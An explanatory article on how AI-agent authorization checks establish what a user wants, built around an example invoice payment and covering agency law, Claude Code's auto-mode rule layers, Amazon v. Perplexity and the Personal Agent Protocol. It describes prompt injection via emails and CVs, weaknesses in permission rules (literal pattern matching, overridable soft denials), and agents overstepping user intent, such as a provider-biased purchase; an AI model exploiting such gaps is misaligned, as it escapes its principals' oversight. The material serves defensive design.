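# How AI agent authorization establishes what the user wants and permits

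## What does an authorization check need to know about the user?

An AI agent is a program, driven by a language model, that acts for someone through other software, for example by sending a message, deleting a file or paying a bill. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for and whose authority it uses. An authorization check allows or refuses a proposed action before it takes effect. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) places this check after the agent proposes an action and before the point at which the action can no longer simply be cancelled and any mistake has to be repaired.

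*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model's output as one input to the authorization decision and leaves the decision itself to other code, because the model can misread a request or be misled by other people's text. That code may run at the service the agent is trying to use, such as a bank, in the agent's runtime (the ordinary program that feeds text to the model and carries out what the model proposes), or in a gateway between the two.

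Suppose Dana asks her assistant to pay the plumber's March invoice, which is in her mailbox. When she connected the assistant to her bank account some weeks ago, she gave it permission to pay anyone. Her intent, meaning what she wants done in this task, covers one payment. Her request doesn't include the plumber's account number or the amount, which are both in an email that someone else wrote. The assistant searches the mailbox, reads the email and proposes a transfer of £180 to the account number it found there.

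The proposal is a tool call. A tool is a function that the runtime offers to the model, with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. To call it, the model writes the name and inputs in a fixed format, and the runtime passes them on. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and call them on its own, and recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call. The sample call in the July announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contained the tool's name, a search term, the protocol version and some details of the calling program, but nothing that recorded what a user had asked for.

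### Why ordinary software rarely faced the question

Suppose Dana had paid the plumber on her bank's own website. She would have typed the account number and the amount, seen both on the screen and pressed "Pay", choosing one of the few actions that programmers had already built into the site. The bank would have had to establish that this was Dana and that she could pay from the account. It would have had little reason to doubt that she wanted the payment, since she had just entered the details herself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, calls such clicks and form entries a "clear, auditable grant of intent".

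An agent gets its instructions in looser forms. South's examples include a scanned invoice with a voice command and a long email thread forwarded with a one-line instruction. The agent has to work out from this material what the person wants and how much authority the instruction grants, then make a plan. Nobody has written out the resulting action in advance, and the user may never see its details.

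Older security designs could rely on programs to behave predictably. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that designers often treated authorization as a substitute for trust. Once a program had logged in and obtained its permissions, designers expected it to behave as written. An agent, however, can use the same permission for opposite purposes. In the survey's example, an agent with permission to read email can summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links, depending on the text it is processing.

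Security researchers have long studied a similar problem in the "confused deputy", a program with wide authority that someone with less authority gets to act for them. A conventional program offers an attacker only the actions its programmer built in, but an agent chooses its actions while it runs, and the range of actions available to it is growing. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

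### Four questions about one payment

The decision about Dana's £180 contains four separate questions:

- Who is asking? (authentication)
- What do they have a right to do? (permission)
- What do they want done now? (intent)
- Does this action serve that? (fit)

Authentication is the oldest and best developed of these. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines it as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and the field still uses the tutorial's vocabulary. South points out that when an agent is involved, a service has to recognise both the agent's software and the human user, and capture the user's intention to delegate something to that software.

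A digital signature is strong evidence of where a message came from. The signer's device combines the text with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. The *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists three services: proof of origin, proof of integrity and "non-repudiation", which means that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. A valid signature proves which key was used and that the text is unaltered, but not that the text is what anyone meant. If malicious software on Dana's laptop showed her one payment and submitted a different one to be signed with her key, the signature would still be valid.

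Much of the recent official work on agents starts from identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the identity layer now being built on the web will show who is making a request without settling whether to grant it.

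Permission is a standing matter. Saltzer and Schroeder define a permission as a particular form of allowed access, so that permission to read a file differs from permission to write to it. Systems commonly keep permissions in an access control list, which is attached to a resource and, in the wording of the entry for NIST's *access control list*, enumerates the entities "permitted to access the resource". The list for Dana's bank account has Dana on it. (A capability works the other way round: the program holds an unforgeable reference that both names the resource and permits its use.)

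Dana's assistant is a separate program, so it must prove to the bank that it has been given access. It does this with a token, a piece of data it sends with each request, usually under a standard named OAuth. Many tokens work for whoever holds them. Surapani and colleagues make this point about the simplest credential, a fixed secret called an API key, which doesn't let the service distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. Dana's token shows that the bank granted access to her account, but it contains no information about the plumber.

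A user's intent changes from one task to the next. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, distinguish whether a token permits a call from whether the user's current request justifies it. In their example, an organisation lets an agent read records and export them in bulk, because some tasks require each. If a user then asks for a summary of recent records, a bulk export would pass every permission check even though nobody asked for it. The same problem would arise in Dana's case if the assistant came across an electricity bill in the mailbox and paid that too.

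A user can also want something she isn't permitted to do. Dana might want the plumber's bill to come out of her employer's account, but the check should block the payment. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of how agents handle user permissions, treats permissions and alignment with the user's intent as related but distinct, and notes that permissions must sometimes work against what the user is trying to do. Evidence of intent can therefore narrow what Dana's permissions allow but should never widen it. Zhu and Wang build this rule into their design.

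An authorization check has no access to Dana's thoughts, so it relies on a record of intent, which is any data it treats as evidence of what the principal wants. Her typed message is one such record, and a click on a confirmation screen would be another. The bank token also counts, but it is weak evidence about this invoice because it predates the request by weeks. Zhu and Wang distinguish the intent a user expresses in a trusted message, the intent that software infers from that message, and the part of the inferred intent that the standing permissions allow. The software can infer the wrong intent even if Dana's message is clear.

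Fit is the comparison between the record and the action. Zhu and Wang describe a user who asks for an entry of 23.50 and an agent that proposes 2350. The type of action is right and the user has permission, but the amount is wrong. Code can catch that error because the request states the figure, whereas Dana's request doesn't state one. Bhatia and Neuman make a similar distinction between whether an action stays under a budget or uses only approved tools, which has a yes-or-no answer, and whether it does what the user actually wanted, which a system can only estimate.

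### Who could tell the check what it needs

For authorization, Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by seven items: the chain of principals, the operation, its target, its arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the evidence of provenance. Provenance means where a piece of data came from and who handled it. The list has no separate item for what the user wants, and delegated scope is the closest. For Dana's payment, the items look like this.

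| What the check would have to know | Who could tell it | What may stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The request comes from Dana's assistant, working for Dana | The services that logged Dana in and issued the assistant's credentials | Whether someone else's text has steered the assistant since |
| Dana may pay from this account | The bank | Very little: the bank keeps the list |
| Dana wants an invoice paid now | Dana, through the runtime that stored her message | Whether she has changed her mind |
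| Which email is the plumber's March invoice | Dana; otherwise the assistant's search | Whether March has two invoices, or a reminder and a correction |
| The payee's account number | The plumber; the bank, if Dana has paid this plumber before | Whether the plumber wrote the email |
| The amount | The plumber; Dana, if they agreed a price | Whether the bill matches the work |
| Nobody has paid the invoice already | The bank's payment history | Cash, or a payment from another account |
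| Dana accepts the bill | Dana | Whether she had read it when she asked |

No single party holds all of this information, and what a check can use depends on where it runs. A check at the bank has the token, the account number, the amount and years of payment history, but not Dana's message. A check in the runtime has her message and the email, but only the account information that the bank chooses to share.

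The account number and the amount are the difficult rows, because by the time they reach the check they look like any other inputs. Whoever wrote the email sent them to Dana's mailbox, a mail tool passed them to the model, and the model copied them into the tool call. Surapani and colleagues single out the email inbox as both a resource that the agent needs permission to read and a channel through which strangers can put text in front of the agent.

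That second role makes prompt injection possible. A prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that causes it to act on someone else's wishes, such as a hidden passage in a job applicant's CV that gets a screening system to approve the applicant. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this example. The post traces the weakness to the way a language model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, without enforcing a boundary between instructions and data.

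Zhu and Wang's response is to let only the user's authenticated message grant authority. Attachments, web pages and tool results may inform the agent's plan, but they cannot expand what the check will accept. This works well for the electricity bill, because nothing in Dana's message justifies paying it, whatever the email with the bill contains. It only partly solves the plumber's case, because Dana's message authorises the payment but leaves the payee and amount to a document. The check has nothing to compare the £180 with unless it accepts the email, and then it would be treating a stranger's figures as hers. When the target of a request is not yet known, as when a user asks the agent to delete whichever duplicate record it finds, Zhu and Wang have the agent find the candidates and show them to the user first. The agent gets authority to delete only after the user has picked one. If the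 plumber's payment were handled the same way, Dana would see the account number and the amount before any money moved.

Dana might still approve the wrong payments. Someone who knows she hired a plumber could email a plausible invoice with a different account number. The email need not contain any instruction to the agent, and an agent that followed Dana's words exactly would pay the invoice. Comparing the account number with the bank's record of earlier payments to the plumber would reveal the change. If she hasn't used this plumber before, the right number has to come from him by some route other than that email.

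## Is there a fact about what the user wants, or only evidence of it?

Dana typed one sentence, and the assistant proposed a complete bank transfer. Whether she wanted that transfer depends on how the assistant got from her sentence to the proposal.

### From a wish to a payment

Dana wants to pay the plumber what she owes him for the work he did in March. She would rather not pay for the kitchen tap, which still drips, and she assumes the money will come out of her current account. She types only "pay the plumber's March invoice", which leaves out both the tap and the account. Her instruction is also ambiguous in a way her wish wasn't, because a March invoice could be one dated in March or one for work done in March.

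The assistant then interprets the words. It chooses an email of 2 April and takes "pay" to mean the full amount, today, adding three decisions that Dana never made. Next, the runtime may turn this interpretation into a structured permission, a set of fields that a program can compare with a proposed action: one payment, this account number, no more than £180, valid until midnight. The fields look more exact than anything Dana wrote, but they are only as accurate as the interpretation behind them. They also leave out her reason for paying. If the plumber writes an hour later that Dana's husband has settled the bill in cash, the permission is still valid. Finally, the bank makes the transfer, which may have effects that nobody considered, such as overdrawing the account.

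Clearer wording would reduce the guesswork but not end it. In a passage reprinted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the nineteenth-century jurist Francis Lieber gives the example of a housekeeper who hands a servant money and says "fetch some soupmeat". She doesn't say which shop to use, how much meat to buy, or that the meat should be fit to eat. Spelling all of that out might take her as much effort as buying the meat herself.

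### Five kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence about a user's intent are common, and they differ most in who writes them.

| Evidence | Who writes it | In Dana's case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text request | Dana | "Pay the plumber's March invoice" | Whatever she left out, and which of several readings she meant |
| Direct selection | Software lists the options; Dana picks one | She clicks one invoice out of three | Whether the right invoice was on the list, and what she wants done with it |
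| Standing rule | Dana or an administrator, in advance | "Never pay more than £200 without asking me" | Whether she wants any particular payment below £200 |
| Confirmation | The agent or the runtime writes a description; Dana answers | She presses "Yes" under "Pay £180 to this account?" | Whether she read it, and whether it matches what the bank receives |
| Inferred preference | Software, from her past behaviour | She paid her last four repair bills on the day they came | Whether she would do the same this time |

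A confirmation can be the most specific of the five, since it can show both the payee and the amount, but Dana contributes only a yes. That yes means little if she gives it from habit, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A standing rule has a different weakness because it only sets a limit. Dana's £200 ceiling is a good reason to stop a payment of £2,000, but it gives the agent no reason to make one of £180.

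Past behaviour is the only evidence in the table that Dana didn't give as an instruction to anyone. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, includes tasks in which the current instruction overrides an old pattern, recent behaviour suggests that a preference is changing, or the usual option isn't available. An agent that just repeats past behaviour can fail in all of these cases.

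### Three requests that test the idea of "ground truth"

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the correct answers used to score a model's guesses. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) calls humans the "only available ground-truth oracle" for whether an action fits their goals. This assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone asks, which is true for some requests.

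Suppose that Dana's mailbox holds two March invoices from the plumber and she has one in mind. Her message is vague, but there is a fact about which invoice she meant, and she could state it at once. *π-Bench* (2026) tests personal-assistant agents on tasks with "hidden intents" like this, which the user's first message omits but the agent can recover from earlier sessions, from files or by asking a focused question. Wang and colleagues cite experiments on software tasks in which asking raised the success rate by up to 74%. But a vague message doesn't always have a specific preference behind it. If Dana doesn't care whether the money goes today or tomorrow, the assistant has nothing to discover and may choose either day.

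Now suppose the invoice offers a choice between £180 at once and three instalments of £60, and Dana has never thought about instalments. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that people often construct such preferences during a conversation instead of retrieving them. They asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. In each of ten rounds, participants faced a question about one feature, such as the neckline or the material, and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. Nobody answered all ten without asking for help. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. This is good evidence that help lets people answer, but not that they had an answer beforehand, since other examples might have led the same person to a different one.

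Saracay and colleagues also built a test with simulated shoppers. They represent the features on which a shopper has formed a preference as a set *S*. *S* begins as a small part of *F*, the full set of features, and grows when the agent asks, shows or explains the right thing. Earlier tests in effect assumed that *S* equals *F* from the start. With all preferences supplied in advance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had five turns of conversation and the shopper then chose from its recommendations, together they found it 27.6% of the time. The test can score these choices only because its designers gave each simulated shopper a target item and took the shopper's preferences from that item's features, whereas Dana has no hidden target that settles whether she prefers instalments.

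In the third case, Dana looks at the invoice after the payment, sees that £40 of the £180 was a call-out charge, and is annoyed. She had never heard of call-out charges, so a general question about her wishes would not have prompted the objection. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of agents in online shopping and travel booking, calls this a "triggered" preference, one that forms only when the agent presents the relevant information. All five models tested had the most difficulty with triggered preferences and with preferences that no available option could satisfy. The best model, the now superseded Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference of its simulated user less than 30% of the time. Instructing the models to reason about their own uncertainty didn't improve the results.

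Before the payment, the most anyone could have said was that Dana would object if she saw the charge. That is a kind of fact, but it depends on how the charge is presented to her. If the assistant had listed it next to other plumbers' prices, she might not have minded. Her actual objection came after the payment, too late for the authorization check to use it.

### Inferring the wish or holding to the words

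Even so, there is a good case for treating intent as something to infer, because people can be wrong about their own instructions. If Dana types "May" when she means "March", it is a mistake only because she had March in mind. When she then writes "that's not the one I meant", she is reporting what she had in mind, and an assistant that had inferred it from the mailbox would have been right. Inference is also most of what makes delegation worthwhile. As *iPrefBench* points out, an agent that asks for details it could have found in the user's history defeats the purpose of having an agent.

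The case for treating only outward statements as authoritative is that other people can check them. The bank, the plumber and an auditor can read a message or a rule, but none of them can inspect a wish. If an inference about what the user wants can authorise a payment, anyone who can influence that inference can create authority, including the sender of an email and the company that runs the assistant. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. If the agent may act on inferred preferences, the provider could always explain the choice as the shopper's taste. Her stated limit wouldn't have prevented the purchase either, since both prices are below $500. And if the user has never considered a question, a system that has to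 infer her answer will still produce one and treat its guess as her instruction.

The two positions conflict less if inference and statement are used for different purposes. The assistant can use everything it knows about Dana to decide which invoice to propose, while the check accepts only what she wrote, picked or approved as grounds for moving money. Zhu and Wang's rule that only the user's authenticated message can grant authority works this way. The assistant then has to ask more questions, because a good guess about the payee is never enough to authorize a payment.

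### A review of how systems judge intent

Wang and colleagues argue that most agent security defences are attempts to judge whether an action aligns with the user's intent. They describe two ways to establish that intent. A model can infer it, usually by comparing each proposed action with the user's original prompt, or people can state it themselves by writing rules, approving actions, setting boundaries or marking which sources they trust.

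The review covers 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons, as of April 2026. Two researchers independently sorted a random fifth of the papers and products and agreed on five categories. One then sorted the rest, and the other spot-checked the results. For the products, they relied on public material such as documentation and incident reports. Sixteen of the 21 products let people set boundaries on files, tools or networks, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, and 14 accept written policies. The review found no product that lets users label trusted data, and none that checks actions against the prompt, a check it calls "intent anchoring". It concludes that people are indispensable but that current ways of involving them are poor, because mechanisms that give strong guarantees demand too much attention, while those that demand little give weak guarantees.

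Two of the review's supporting claims are weaker than they appear. It treats its finding that none of the 21 products uses intent anchoring as industry's judgment on the approach, but Anthropic had launched such a check in one of those products, Claude Code, on 24 March. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes documentation that describes a separate model deciding whether each action matches what the user asked for, and Anthropic began making this the default in August. The review also describes the two undeployed categories as the ones that academics study most, but it counts only eight papers and five papers for them, against 13 for written policies.

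Its better argument is that a more capable model can't settle which invoice Dana means if neither her prompt nor anything else available to the model does. But stating intent directly removes less interpretation than the review suggests. In its example, a rule lets an agent read files only inside one project folder. A program can enforce that rule exactly, but the rule doesn't establish whether reading a particular file serves the task. Intent anchoring also starts from something a person wrote, and the two routes differ mainly in who interprets the text and when.

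### How agency law deals with incomplete instructions

Courts have long had to decide what a human agent, such as a buyer or a bookkeeper, was entitled to do on vague instructions. In the United States, they often consult the Restatement, a summary of judge-made law. Under section 2.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to take an action if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes the agent to take it, and that belief accords with the principal's "manifestations" to the agent. A manifestation is an expression in words or conduct. The principal need not actually want the action taken, so an agent who reasonably misreads the principal still has authority.

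Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Someone asked to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account. Someone asked to buy rare books may sign the purchase contract, but may not agree to a clause in it that sends the principal's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. If the agent knows that the principal uses a word in a special sense, that sense applies. Otherwise the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the words in context. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that an agent may in some circumstances have a duty to ask. Finding two matching invoices would be a natural time to do so.

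The standard leaves room for choices that the principal might dislike. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), an employer tells an assistant that a document must reach another city by nine the next morning, and the assistant picks a $150 courier over services at $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, since the employer stressed urgency and didn't mention price. In Riedl and Desai's version, the employer sets a $100 limit, so an agent who spends $150 exceeds that authority and may owe the difference. When a principal grants wide discretion, the agent's reasonable acts bind the principal, even if the principal later regrets granting it. Dana's annoyance about the call-out charge therefore doesn't undo the payment, provided that her message could reasonably be read as permission to pay the whole invoice.

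Under section 2.03, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal and can trace that belief to the principal's own manifestations. According to *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, apparent agency can never arise solely from the alleged agent's own acts.

Suppose Dana employs a human bookkeeper. She writes to the bank that the bookkeeper may pay anyone from her account, but privately tells the bookkeeper to pay only the plumber. If the bookkeeper also pays the electricity bill, the bookkeeper has no actual authority to do so, but the bank could reasonably rely on Dana's letter. In the assistant's case, the bank token resembles the letter, and Dana's typed message resembles the private instruction. Withdrawing the instruction wouldn't be enough to protect her, because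 under section 3.11 apparent authority doesn't end just because actual authority does.

This is a workable answer to the question of ground truth because nobody has to establish what Dana really wanted, only what she expressed, to whom, and how that person could reasonably interpret it. It is harder to apply to software. Kleinberger (2011), in a treatise on agency law, writes that a computer program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* likewise accepts agency law only as an analogy, since a legal agent has to consent to the role. Human agents also know that they may be liable for exceeding their authority, which gives them a reason to read instructions carefully, and software has no such liability.

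The phrase "reasonably believes" is also hard to apply, because researchers have no settled way to establish what a language model believes. A check would instead have to test what a reasonable person would have concluded from the same messages. A court does this after a dispute, with evidence from both sides, but a check has to do it before the action, usually without input from anyone. Most people would call it unreasonable for a shopping agent to buy a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Riedl and Desai mention an agent that did so, and they point out that the right choice is less obvious after an outbreak of bird flu.

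It is also uncertain how courts will treat the bank's side of the transaction. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes relying less on appearances by giving third parties a verifiable chain of authority that shows when and under what conditions a user authorised an agent. Such a chain would help the bank see what Dana had granted, but the bank would still have to interpret "the plumber's March invoice".

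## Whose word counts when the user, the employer and the website disagree?

Only Dana tells the assistant what to do about the plumber, but agents often work under instructions from several parties. Suppose Dana writes software for a travel company that gives her Claude Code, and she asks it to put a new version of the booking site online. Her employer requires a colleague to review every release first. Anthropic ships Claude Code with a list of actions to block, and the company that hosts the site decides which programs may connect to its computers.

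Each party has a legitimate say over something different. Dana sets the goal, since she knows which task she is working on. Her employer sets limits, because it owns the code and has to deal with the damage if a release fails. Anthropic sets defaults, which apply until someone with a better claim to decide changes them. The host sets the rules for who may use its computers and on what terms.

The user, the employer and the website can each give permission only for what they have authority over, so none of them can consent for another. Dana can't waive the review, even if she is in a hurry. Her employer may let staff publish releases, but that isn't evidence that she wants to publish this one. An action has to stay within the limits set by all three.

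The roles can overlap. If a manager assigns Dana the release, the goal comes from her employer too, and Dana may set limits of her own. A check therefore has to account for both who gave an instruction and in what role.

### How Claude Code ranks its rules

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model called the classifier judges actions. Anthropic's documentation describes two layers of rules. In the first, ordinary code compares each command with patterns that deny it, allow it or require a prompt. In the second, the classifier interprets rules written in plain English. Administrators write their rules in "managed settings", which developers can't edit.

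| Rule | Who can write it | Can Dana's request override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule in managed settings | The administrator | No. The runtime blocks the action before the classifier sees it |
| Ask rule | Dana, in her settings | No. The prompt appears anyway, and she can approve the action there |
| Hard denial | Anthropic supplies one, against sending data outside; Dana and the administrator can add more | No |
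| Soft denial | Anthropic supplies several, including one on releases to a live site; Dana and the administrator can add more | Yes, if she describes the exact action |

Dana can also lift a soft denial in advance by writing an "allow" rule, which acts as a standing exception. Neither these rules nor her requests can lift a hard denial.

A request has to be specific to count as authorization. In Anthropic's example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. By the same test, "release the new booking site to production" should lift the built-in soft denial on releases, but "finish the booking update" should not.

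A soft denial is best understood as a guess about what the user intends. Few people who ask for a tidy project want its history overwritten, so the classifier blocks that action unless Dana says she wants it. On this reading, she is correcting the guess when she unblocks the action, which is consistent with the rule that evidence of intent can narrow a user's permissions but never widen them. A hard denial is a limit that applies whatever she wants.

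An employer can easily put a limit in the wrong list. If Dana's administrator writes the review requirement as a soft denial, she can override it with one clear sentence or with an allow rule in her own settings. Anthropic warns in its documentation that combining the two sets of rules is "additive, not a hard policy boundary". Dana can't delete her administrator's entries, but she can add exceptions to the soft ones. Anthropic tells administrators to use a deny rule in managed settings for actions that must never run.

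The first layer enforces its rules strictly but matches commands literally. An ask rule for one form of a command doesn't match the same command in another form, so the prompt may never appear. Even a narrow allow rule can match too much and let a destructive variation run without being checked by the classifier, unless someone turns on a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier. A plain-English rule can cover all the variations, but then the employer depends on a model to recognise them.

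A rule's authority also depends on where it is written. The classifier ignores rules written for it in a project's settings files, because those files are distributed with the code and any contributor could have added exceptions. It does read the project's CLAUDE.md, a free-text file of notes for the agent. Anthropic's example of such a note is "never force push", which could at worst delay the work if a stranger added it. A note that permitted something would be riskier, and the file's format doesn't prevent anyone from adding one.

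Anthropic's own rules are defaults that users can replace. If a user rewrites one of the classifier's lists and leaves out a short marker, the built-in rules for that list no longer apply, even the hard denial against sending data outside. Dana therefore has more power over Anthropic's rules when she edits her settings than when she types a request. She may not have written all of those settings herself, because a setup command has Claude Code draft entries from the project's files and the commands it ran in recent sessions. Dana accepts or rejects the draft as a whole.

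### Amazon's refusal and the shopper's permission

An employer can settle most conflicts with its staff's agents by choosing the agents' settings. A website can't do this with a customer's agent, and the customer can't change the website's rules. A conflict of this kind went to court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to apply the act to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

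Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser whose built-in assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. According to an article on Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get around technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon until trial and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the federal act and its Californian equivalent. Perplexity had continued to access Amazon's systems after Amazon sent a letter telling it to stop, and had sent private user data to its own servers. She treated a site's refusal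 as outweighing a customer's permission, relying on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision against a company that kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook had told it to stop.

The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. The act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization, and the court described Comet's assistant as "a tool, not a person" (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Shopping Agent*). The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the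 World, 2026). The court pointed out that the assistant relies on the user's direction and can't operate wholly independently.

The court decided who had entered Amazon's computers, and under its answer Perplexity probably needed no authorization of its own. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether the shopper's permission outranked Amazon's refusal, although news reports could easily give the impression that the shopper's permission had prevailed.

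The ruling is also narrow. It concerns a temporary order, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found Amazon unlikely to win on the two anti-hacking laws. That doesn't settle whether a site could sue on other grounds, such as a breach of its terms of use. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) also says the court ruled "on the facts presented". The facts would be different for an agent that ran entirely on its maker's servers and signed in from there.

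Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The refusal left the August ruling in place.

Amazon has a reasonable case for having a say. It owns the computers, and sharing a password doesn't give a customer the right to decide which companies' software may use them. If an agent passes for a human, Amazon also can't tell whether an order came from the customer or from a program's mistake, though it may have to handle the return.

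On the other side, the digital-rights group EFF supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined. EFF argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool, so a law about unauthorized access gives Amazon no claim against the toolmaker. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the court Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. The judges had some sympathy with the concern about competition, and MediaPost quotes their view that the order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

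When Amazon blocks an agent for commercial reasons, an authorization check shouldn't treat the block as a sign that the shopper didn't want the purchase. Amazon would have the same reason to block an agent that followed every instruction perfectly. Its motive doesn't settle whether it may refuse, since shops can turn business away for selfish reasons.

### What the Personal Agent Protocol shows a business

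If the agent signs in as the customer, a website can block it or let it do everything the customer can do. The Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", aims to offer something in between. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for companies, announced it on 6 October 2026 with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. The project's home page, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, gives a hotel as an example. Any agent may search for rooms, an agent may see reservations after the user signs in, and it may book a room with the user's approval.

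Suppose Dana asks her assistant to return a jacket. The assistant first reads a file that lists the ways to connect and sign in, which the shop keeps at a fixed address on its website. It then opens a guest session and asks about the returns policy. When the shop needs to see the order, Dana signs in on the shop's own page, so the assistant never has her password. She also chooses how much access to give the assistant. The same session then covers the shop's website, its programming interfaces and any conversation with the shop's own agent. Some shops may also let the assistant sign in with Dana's credentials.

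The shop writes the list of permissions that Dana chooses from. In the October draft of the protocol, she could choose only between read-only access and permission to make changes, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) by poppy.md, an independent tracker. Version 1.0 followed in November. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces its sample file, which has separate permissions for orders and saved addresses, describes each in plain language, and marks changes to orders as "irreversible".

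After Dana signs in, the shop knows which account the assistant is acting for and what access she granted. The assistant signs its messages with its own key, so the shop can also tell which agent it is dealing with. In conversations, each side states whether a person or an AI is speaking. The protocol also limits what the shop learns about Dana's accounts elsewhere. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software for the October draft that gives her a different identifier at each company, so companies can't use the identifier to connect her accounts.

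None of this includes what Dana asked for. According to the tracker's comparison page, poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), the protocol's central question is whether the customer has allowed this agent to act on their account here, and how far. Permission to change orders covers both exchanges and refunds, so the assistant could request a refund when Dana wanted an exchange. The permission also lasts until she or the shop withdraws it, so it is no more evidence about next month's request than her bank token was about the plumber.

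An extension to the October draft addresses this. As Charles describes it, the company writes out the proposed action in a numbered revision, the person approves that exact revision, and the agent then confirms it. The shop would then have evidence that Dana approved one particular return on terms she had seen. But PyTorchKR lists signed approvals and payments tied to an approval as plans for after version 1.0. Without a signature, a shop that hears of Dana's approval only through her assistant has to trust the assistant's report.

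Some companies add a check of their own. The bank Mercury lets agents request transfers, but sends the money only after the request passes the account's approval policy. When an agent finds an upgrade, Turkish Airlines requires the user's approval before payment.

The argument for the protocol is that without it, companies keep improving their detection of agents and agents keep getting better at avoiding it, which wastes effort. The protocol also lets customers allow an agent to view an account without changing anything, which they can't do by sharing a password. It could be widely used. PyTorchKR reports that more than 100 companies have joined as design partners, that every Shopify store publishes the file automatically, and that Meta's personal agent, Muse, looks for the file first on every site it visits. But on 17 November, three Shopify stores and Mercury were still publishing files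 in version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't use. Stripe and Shopify also support a rival protocol run by Visa, according to *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

The main objection from the user's side is that companies still decide which agents to allow and what those agents may do, so customers can choose only from what the companies permit. If Amazon adopted the protocol, it could still refuse Comet, and Perplexity's customers would have to shop without the assistant or let it sign in as them.

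## How do capability systems tie permission to what the user chose?

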